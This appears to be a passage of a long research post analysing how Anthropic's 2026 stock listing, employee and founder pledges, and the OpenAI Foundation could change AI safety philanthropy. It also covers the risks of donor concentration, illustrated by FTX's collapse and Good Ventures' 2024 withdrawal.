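The pledges therefore gained about $70 billion on paper in less than two weeks, without anybody promising anything new.

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, though the restrictions loosen in stages. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, certain employees and insiders could sell some of their holdings from the first day, with later releases tied to earnings announcements. MarketBeat mentions another release due on 15 December. The day after the debut, two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of shares,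 about 1.4 per cent of an average founder's stake, to the banks running the offering. The sales don't show whether they will donate the money.

### Four sources of promised money

The founders' pledges are the largest of four promises. The others are employees' pledged donations, shares that Anthropic will add to those donations, and a company-controlled fund. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates for these three, which assume a share price of about $95. The figures below use the offer price instead and include the founders' pledges.

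| Promise | Value at $83, $ billion | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders: 80% of their equity | 112 | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | 20 | Each employee |
| Anthropic's match | 46 | The same employees |
| Public Benefit Fund: 5% of shares | 71 | Anthropic |
| **Total** | **249** | |

The total is about 17 per cent of $1.5 trillion, which is reasonably close to Anthropic's own figure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports the company's statement that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will serve public purposes. The headline figure of $156 billion leaves out the founders.

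Anthropic matches donated shares three-to-one for longer-serving employees and one-to-one for newer ones. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges staff made before 30 September. The estimates imply that about two-thirds of the pledged value qualifies for the three-to-one rate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* says about half of employees take part.

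In October, Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company committed 5 per cent of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and its board can add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The first such rise would be reached at $124.50 a share. The price on 4 December was slightly above that, and an extra 2 per cent would have been worth more than $40 billion, but the board doesn't have to add it.

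The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Unlike a US private foundation, which generally has to pay out about 5 per cent of its assets each year, it has no required payout. Anthropic chose the structure to be able to switch between forms of giving, and has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The first announced commitment is $200 million, about 0.3 per cent of the fund's value at the offer price, to study and address AI's effects on workers.

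The fund may give little to AI safety. Anthropic says it does its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value, and it wants the fund to do other things, such as make large gifts to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly.

### From pledges to yearly grants for AI safety

A forecast of yearly grants needs three numbers besides the value of the pledge:

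yearly AI safety money = pledge × share honoured × share for AI safety ÷ years

The table applies this to the founders' $112 billion.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share honoured | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Share for AI safety | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Years | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| **AI safety money per year** | **$0.09 billion** | **$0.9 billion** | **$4.0 billion** |

The high result is 43 times the low one (3.6 × 4 × 3). Changing the share price from $73.85 to $126 changes each result by a factor of only 1.7. For now, the founders' decisions affect the result far more than the share price does, though a crash on the scale of FTX's would change that. The formula assumes that the shares keep the same value while the founders give them away.

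The middle column would add nearly as much as the roughly $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Under the same assumptions, the employees' pledges and the match would add about $0.5 billion a year.

#### Will the founders keep their promises?

Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report on the expected boom in giving, notes that the founders made their pledges voluntarily and can withdraw them. Most of the wealthiest American billionaires have given away very little. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

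There are reasons to expect more from Anthropic's founders. They made a specific, public promise to give away 80 per cent, and at least two of them, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have also pledged at least 10 per cent of their income. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer he thought they would eventually follow through, partly because they couldn't think of much else to do with so much money. If they fulfilled only 25 per cent of the promise, the low value, they would give away a fifth of their equity, which is still a far larger share than most billionaires have given.

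Matching gives employees a stronger incentive to keep their pledges. An employee with the better match who donates $1 million of shares directs $4 million to charity, including $3 million in matching funds that would be lost if they kept the shares.

#### How much will go to AI safety?

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that most of the money will go to organisations associated with effective altruism and to AI safety research. AI safety's share could vary widely, because effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare. Even at one funder, Coefficient Giving, AI safety's share rose from about 12 per cent historically to 35 per cent in 2025.

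The movement's influence on the staff is also easy to overstate. Dagens PS reports that the Financial Times found more than 60 current and former employees who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income. That is equivalent to roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's workforce of about 5,300, whereas about half of employees take part in the share match. But early employees own much more than recent ones, so those who pledged could control far more than 1 per cent of the money.

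After allowing for broken promises and other causes, the adviser to AI safety donors guessed that 17 per cent of the founders' wealth, or 21 per cent of the pledged amount, would pay for good AI safety work. The middle column implies only 12 per cent. Under the adviser's guess, the founders would provide about $1.6 billion a year for 15 years, but the adviser called the numbers extremely rough and asked someone to investigate them properly.

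One of the first gifts to become public will go to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, rather than to AI safety. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one founder would soon donate to the programme. Some donors may also prefer to give to political causes. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and by March its employees had given $401,250 to four such candidates' campaigns. These political donations could make AI safer, but they wouldn't appear in a count of grants to nonprofits.

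#### How long will it take?

Tuna and Moskovitz took about 15 years from signing the Giving Pledge to approach a spend-down. The Anthropic founders would have to move faster to give everything away in ten years. Callahan said newly rich people tend to give little at first because they are busy, and all seven founders now have a public company to run. Donors can also leave money in a donor-advised fund for years.

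Many of Anthropic's staff expect AI to transform the world soon, which gives them an unusual reason to donate quickly. The founders can also give away most of their shares without losing control of the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and has no economic value. Many founders of other companies delay selling because their votes depend on the shares they keep.

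Recipients may be slower to absorb the money than donors are to give it. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press. AI safety is already short of grantmakers, and few organisations in the field could use an extra $100 million next year.

### How the early forecasts have done

The listing came about seven months before Manifold's median date, after a wait of less than 12 months instead of the 18 traders had expected. A single early date is only mild evidence against a median forecast. By spring 2026 the adviser expected a listing around the end of the year at a value of about $900 billion. The timing was almost right, but the offer price implied 1.7 times that value.

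Transformer's estimate of $37.8 billion was correct on its stated assumption that the company would list at $380 billion. The actual figure, $112 billion, is about three times as high. The company's valuation had risen almost fourfold, but the founders' combined stake was about 9 per cent, not the nearly 13 per cent that Forbes's estimate implied. New investors may have diluted the founders' holdings, or Forbes's estimate may have been too high.

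The winter discussions also underestimated how much employees would pledge. The optimist had started from $21 billion of equity in total, but staff have now pledged about $23 billion at a price of $95, before the company's match. The sceptic's $5 billion looks low as an estimate of pledges, though it may still be a good estimate of what the recipients will get by 2028.

Forecasts of actual giving in 2026 are harder to check. Donor-advised funds already held $250 million, far more than the $30 million threshold, but nobody seems to have published how much they have granted. The adviser's forecast will be more informative. It will be correct only if donations on Coefficient Giving's scale begin between February and August 2027. Most employees should be able to give from about the middle of that period.

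### How this money differs from FTX's

Anthropic's valuation comes from daily public trading, whereas FTX's 2021 valuation came from a private funding round. Anyone can also read Anthropic's financial accounts in its prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand in October.

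Donors can also turn these shares into cash much more easily. About 180 million shares changed hands on 4 December, and the founders have pledged roughly 1.35 billion. If they sold a tenth of that day's volume every trading day, they would finish in less than four months. Trading will probably slow after the first few weeks, and heavy sales by the founders could alarm other investors, but a few years should be enough to sell all the pledged shares.

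Kaufman told Transformer that recipients wouldn't face clawbacks like those after FTX, even if the whole industry collapsed. This seems right for gifts of shares that employees legitimately earned, because FTX's estate was recovering money that FTX itself had given away. Matched shares look fairly safe too, since a company that issues new shares takes nothing from its creditors. Cash gifts from Anthropic, such as the $50 million it recently gave San Francisco, would be more exposed if the company became insolvent soon afterwards.

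Anthropic's share price could fall even if its accounts are honest, which would leave donors with less to give. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and commitments to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. If the shares fell by 80 per cent, the middle forecast would drop from $0.9 billion a year to less than $0.2 billion.

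The donors' fortunes would also fall together, because these new donors all hold the same stock. The seven founders and thousands of employees can still choose independently where to give. Even Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally.

### The OpenAI Foundation

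The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so its funding doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise to donate. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation's stake was about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation also announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, its term for helping society cope with risks from AI.

In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. They may well be the largest by assets, but the OpenAI Foundation has so far given slowly for its size. By late September 2026 it had announced $815 million, about 3 per cent of the $25 billion. It had paid out nearly $200 million, or 0.15 per cent of its stake's 2025 value, far below the 1 per cent a year that Todd thought too slow in 2021.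 A 5 per cent payout would have been $6.5 billion.

Only some of this money goes to AI safety as McAleese defined it. Even the AI resilience programme, with $130 million in grants by mid-2026, is broader than that definition.

A public listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell shares and for OpenAI's employees to donate theirs. OpenAI has filed confidentially for one but doesn't plan to list before 2027, according to Mint.

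The foundation's stake and the four Anthropic promises together come to about $380 billion, which allows a rough check of Ransohoff's estimate. The owners would have to give away nearly 10 per cent of that each year to produce $37 billion annually, whereas Good Ventures gave 3.8 per cent or less in 2025. Her estimate also covers other companies and describes what people intend to give. It is probably much too high as a forecast of yearly donations in the next few years.

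### Conflicts of interest for recipients

Some of the organisations that could use this money assess the company it comes from. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do these reviews. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, so he knows both philanthropy and the company well.

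A reviewer funded by such donors has two reasons to be gentle. The donors might dislike a harsh report, and a report that lowered Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of the reviewer's future grants. Even an honest reviewer can feel this pressure, and it could also affect which problems an organisation studies.

Transformer asked several organisations about their rules on donations. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, told Transformer that it also refuses donations from their executives and from anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. In practice it has been stricter, turning down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from AI company employees.

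Strict funding rules put an organisation at a disadvantage when most of the new money comes from the same few companies. METR can't benefit directly from a boom in Anthropic donations, so it still depends on other donors while better-funded organisations compete for the same staff. Other donors could respond by concentrating on groups that refuse this money. An extra $10 million from someone with no AI shares would be worth more to METR than to an organisation that Anthropic's staff are eager to fund.

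Donors' own beliefs may further limit which kinds of work get funded. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Critics expect Anthropic employees to prefer funding research that AI companies find useful over campaigns to slow those companies down. That preference could be sincere, since people who thought building advanced AI was a mistake would be less likely to work at Anthropic. A forecast of total AI safety funding wouldn't reflect it, because the total counts $1 billion for technical research the same as $1 billion for pause campaigns.

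Donation rules are harder to apply when money passes through intermediaries. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, doesn't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. But Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, invites outside donors to contribute to its AI safety fund. If Anthropic employees contribute, some of their money could indirectly pay for journalism about their employer.

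## What dependence on a few donors cost and what reduces it

Donations from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI could make AI safety less dependent on Good Ventures, but they could also make it dependent on the two companies' share prices. A new donor adds more protection against one existing donor going bankrupt, becoming poorer or changing plans than against several donors becoming poorer together.

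### Measuring concentration

A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of the total. The sum is 1 for a single donor and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for four equal donors. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration, so a sum of 0.25 is equivalent to four equal donors.

In 80,000 Hours' 2021 table, Good Ventures held 49 per cent of the committed funds and FTX's founders held 36 per cent. The squares of those two shares add up to 0.37, and the other entries together add less than 0.01. The reciprocal of that sum is about 2.7, so the funds were about as concentrated as if 2.7 donors had held equal shares.

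| | Largest share | Sum of squares | Equivalent equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock for all causes, July 2021 | Good Ventures, 49% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Flow to AI safety, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, 62% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Flow to AI safety, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Expected flow to AI safety, 2026 | Coefficient Giving, 56% | 0.38 | 2.6 |

(The 2022 row uses McAleese's totals for the four main funders. The rows for 2025 and 2026 use the mid-2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.)

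Stock and flow can point to different risks. FTX's founders were giving only millions of dollars a year in mid-2021, so yearly grants would not have shown the risk from the donor whose failure soon did the most damage. The 2025 row has a similar limitation, because the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety that year and most Anthropic shareholders couldn't yet donate on a large scale.

Yearly funding did not become less concentrated in the three years after FTX failed, although the field had seen the danger. Other funders grew, but Coefficient Giving grew faster. The change from 2.1 to 1.8 is small enough that McAleese's narrower definition of AI safety could explain it.

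The improvement expected in 2026 depends partly on Manifund's guesses about giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. If neither gave anything more after mid-year, Coefficient Giving's share of funding would be 67 per cent, and funding would again be as concentrated as if it came from about 2.1 equal donors.

Counting funders can also misstate the number of donors. Longview advises many people, so counting it as one donor makes the field look more concentrated than it is. Tallinn provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money and has also backed Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaker, so counting funders makes him look like more than one donor. Manifund warns that some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which now makes its own grants. Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture.

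Even the size of the whole field is uncertain. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's reported $168 million would be only 22 to 37 per cent of that, but the implied total and the $168 million are probably based on different definitions.

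### When a donor goes bankrupt or becomes poorer

FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the first damaging news report. Recipients lost unpaid grants and then faced demands to return money they had already spent.

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, settled with the FTX estate. Its late-2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, says that it returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15 per cent on legal fees. That left it with about 35 per cent of the money, after it had done most of the work the money was for. Its head also devoted most of his energy for a year to the legal defence.

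Tallinn and a partner organisation provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance on later grants. Tallinn would withhold half of what his fund recommended for Lightcone until the withheld money reached $1.29 million. FTX's failure therefore reduced Lightcone's income from a different donor for years.

A fall in a donor's wealth is slower than a collapse like FTX's and doesn't affect past grants. After its assets shrank in 2022, Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises but raised its standard for new grants, which mainly hurt people who were about to apply.

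The change affected GiveWell more than AI safety groups. In April 2023, GiveWell's median projection was that Open Philanthropy would give it $251 million that year, $102 million in 2024 and $71 million in 2025. Falling wealth was only part of the reason. Berger, posting as albrgr (2024), wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that a "chaotic macro environment" had led Open Philanthropy to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI. When a donor has less to give, the loss falls mostly on the causes the donor now ranks lower, which did not include AI safety this time but might in future.

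### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

A donor can also withdraw from an area while it still has plenty of money. In summer 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas and, by default, stop entering new ones. This was its own decision, not Open Philanthropy's. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. Good Ventures said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

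Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it stopped funding, but a commenter listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing and "digital minds" (whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration). Good Ventures also stopped supporting efforts to build the rationality community, a movement centred on LessWrong that took an early interest in AI risk.

Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz explained that money had once felt almost unlimited and people had assumed his other resources were too, but each new area also used up attention, energy and political influence. He felt responsible for whatever his money supported and no longer wanted to answer for work he didn't believe in. He objected when readers reduced these reasons to a fear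 of bad publicity.

FTX's failure may have made the withdrawal more likely. Moskovitz wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the beginning of a period with several major donors, and that he became "quite fixated" on the problem after FTX collapsed. A second large donor relieves some of the pressure on the first, so losing the second can make the first more reluctant to give.

An amount that was less than 5 per cent of Good Ventures' giving could be a large part of a recipient's budget. Lightcone's spending had already fallen from about $8 million a year to $3 million during 2023. In late 2024 it had around $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending. It very roughly estimated that losing FTX and Good Ventures had removed two-thirds of its funding, and that the advance from Tallinn had used up half of the rest.

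Lightcone said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still considered LessWrong well worth funding. Lightcone had an obvious interest in saying so, but an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on its earlier grants also called LessWrong's past effect strongly positive. The grantmaker explained that Good Ventures' exit had left Open Philanthropy without a decision on further funding. Lightcone therefore lost the money without anyone at Open Philanthropy having concluded that its work was poor.

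The clearest figures come from outside AI safety. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* describes Wild Animal Initiative, which got about half of its $4 million yearly budget from Open Philanthropy. Its existing grant ran until June 2026, almost two years after the announcement that this funding would end. The Navigation Fund then made a non-binding promise of about $1 million to continue the payments until the end of that year. The charity still expected to cut its budget, mostly by giving academic researchers 50 to 80 per cent less.

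Another grantee, the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also had part of its lost funding replaced. According to an account in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the Navigation Fund promised to sustain its insect work through 2026. Its research on digital minds lost significant funding and received some replacement money, but no long-term commitments.

In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again and to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. By then, groups in these areas had spent more than a year looking for other funding. Open Philanthropy's commitments to AI safety doubled over the same period, so yearly totals would not have shown the problem.

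### Many donors with the same shares

New donors protect a field from falling share prices only if their fortunes don't fall together. Suppose that *n* donors have equal fortunes, that each fortune has a yearly volatility of *σ*, and that the correlation between any two fortunes is *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means they move independently, and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. The volatility of their combined wealth is then

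σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

This gives the following results if each fortune has a volatility of 50 per cent.

| Number of donors | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 35% | 47% | 50% |
| 10 | 16% | 45% | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 45% | 50% |

Having ten donors with unrelated fortunes instead of one cuts the volatility of funding by more than two-thirds, but there is no reduction if all ten hold Anthropic shares. Even when the correlation between donors' fortunes is 0.8, going from ten donors to a hundred reduces volatility very little.

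The same problem appears in today's promised wealth. At Anthropic's offer price, the four Anthropic promises, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Moskovitz and Good Ventures fortune come to about $400 billion. Counted by who decides where the money goes, with thousands of employees acting separately, this is equivalent to about 6.6 equal donors. Counted by where the wealth comes from, it is equivalent to only 2.0. Even that may be too generous, since both AI companies would probably lose value if investors turned against AI. (Most of this money may never go to AI safety, so these figures describe the risk to the donors' wealth and don't forecast the field's income.)

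Having more donors still helps if one of them changes plans or breaks a promise, because the others can decide differently. But donors' views may also be correlated. Transformer warned of groupthink because many Anthropic employees share a worldview with the people who run AI safety organisations.

AI shares have an advantage as a source of safety funding because they tend to rise when investors expect rapid progress in AI, which is when safety work is likely to be most urgent. But Anthropic's shares could fall because a competitor did better or computing cost too much, and neither would make advanced AI any safer.

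### Reserves and early payment

If an organisation spends $4 million a year and loses a donor who provided half of that, it needs $1 million in reserve for every six months it takes to replace the donor. Cutting costs early makes a reserve last longer. Wild Animal Initiative estimated that the Navigation Fund's $1 million would keep it going for three more months at its current budget, or five if it cut the budget by 40 per cent.

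Reserves help with almost any sudden loss of income, but they are expensive for a whole field. If every recipient of the $554 million that Manifund counted for 2025 kept six months' income in the bank, about $277 million would sit unused. Many recipients also can't build reserves. A commenter on Berger's post wrote that funders usually pay charities about what the work costs, which leaves nothing even for raising money from other donors.

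Long grants give some of the same protection. Wild Animal Initiative had time to plan because its grant had two years left. This is fairly good evidence that long grants help when a donor changes priorities but honours existing promises. If the donor goes bankrupt, only money the recipient already has helps, and a clawback can threaten that too.

A donor who pays early can't easily stop a project that turns out badly. Coefficient Giving has accepted some of this risk in its recent two-year and three-year grants, though it may not pay the full amount at the start.

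### Checks on donors and caps on their share

Effective Ventures tightened its checks on donors after FTX. No comparable donor has failed since, so it is too early to know whether the new checks work. Professional investors had put money into FTX without finding the fraud, and a small charity can't expect to do much better. Checks may still reveal an unclear legal structure or a donor who won't answer questions, but a charity can't use them to predict a fall in share prices or a donor's change of mind.

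Capping one donor's share of a grantee's funding limits how much the grantee loses if that donor's money stops, whatever the cause. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees prefer to get no more than about half their funding from Good Ventures, so each dollar from another donor lets them accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage recipients to find other donors.

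If a strict cap had limited Coefficient Giving to half of the field's funding in 2025, the field would have received $308 million instead of $554 million, or 44 per cent less, because other funders gave about $154 million. The same cap would reduce expected funding in 2026 by only about 12 per cent, because the other funders are growing. Caps therefore make most sense for individual organisations that need to appear independent, and they reduce funding less as new donors arrive.

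A fund that becomes independent of a large donor can end up with less money to grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's yearly grants fell by almost half between 2022 and 2024, as it separated from Open Philanthropy, and Manifund's latest estimate is about $3 million a year. The loss of Open Philanthropy's regular support was only one cause of the decline, but small donors didn't replace that money.

### Pooled funds, regrantors and small donors

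The best evidence for an independent pooled fund comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps with money from several donors, and it has raised about $30 million. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, which had been slow to expand its technical safety funding, said it was glad AISTOF had already been making independent grants in that area. This praise is more convincing than AISTOF's own account would be because it comes from a larger funder that AISTOF partly substitutes for, but it doesn't show how much the grants achieved.

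Pooling money also hides who gave it, which is a drawback for policy groups that benefit from identifiable donors. Coefficient Giving therefore usually advises donors separately in this field.

The Future Fund's regrantors all depended on one source of money. One solution is to give an independent grantmaker a large endowment that the donor can't take back. Moskovitz had considered this, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. Many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting the prosecutor Chesa Boudin because a group he had funded backed Boudin years later. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that an endowment would still make funding more diverse, even if it didn't protect Moskovitz's reputation.

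Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building systems to attract more donors, such as Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process for combining the judgements of independent evaluators. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn, who already wanted to give, to pay for this work himself. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

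Lightcone, which built the evaluation process, says the process has distributed more than $100 million over five years and guesses that it made the money at least 20 to 30 per cent more effective. Conflict-of-interest rules stop about half of the evaluators from recommending money for Lightcone, because they know its staff. Lightcone Commons now uses the same process with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Manifund expects it to give $20 million in 2026, about 1 per cent of the total.

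Small donors are the least likely to all stop giving at once, but it takes many of them to replace a foundation. Wild Animal Initiative hoped to raise $240,000, or 6 per cent of its yearly budget, from people giving $10,000 or less. Lightcone thanked four people by name for helping it survive 2023. Together they gave $2.15 million, of which $2 million came from Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Lightcone was still operating a year after its 2024 appeal, when *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025) asked for about $2 million to keep it running through the next year.

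Some organisations can also earn money. Lightcone expected about $2.8 million in yearly revenue from Lighthaven, its conference venue. It estimated that advertising on LessWrong would bring in only about $40,000 a year, while the site costs more than $1 million. Charging customers works for a venue but won't support most safety research.

### The case for large donors

AI safety depends on Good Ventures largely because few others wanted to fund it. By 2025, Open Philanthropy had worked on AI safety for nearly a decade, starting long before most governments or foundations took it seriously. If researchers had waited for five equal donors, the field would have started much later and had fewer trained researchers.

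A large donor can also decide quickly and fund unpopular work without persuading many other donors. Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant in 12 days, which would be hard to match if ten funders each had to investigate and contribute $1 million. One commenter on Berger's post added that a dominant funder can limit support for projects that might discredit the whole movement. The commenter thought FTX had done lasting harm by funding such projects quickly. The drawback is that one funder then has the power to decide what counts as discrediting.

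Turning down a large donor makes sense mainly when the money would compromise the work or commit the recipient to costs it couldn't later cut. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it, and had to keep running the property after Lightcone's income fell. A research group that spends a large grant on a two-year project has less to lose if the donor leaves when the project ends.

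In March 2025, Open Philanthropy described a major change of direction as it began working with more donors. In October, while seeking more funders, Coefficient Giving said it could usually recommend AI safety grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. This is the organisation's own estimate, and it had an interest in attracting donors. If the estimate is roughly right, dependence on Good Ventures was doing the field a lot of harm even while the money was arriving, because excellent projects went unfunded when they didn't suit one donor.

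Coefficient Giving was by then advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and asking for funders who would correct its blind spots. These aims partly conflict, because a new donor who follows its recommendations can fund work that Good Ventures won't support but is unlikely to find a project that Coefficient Giving has overlooked.
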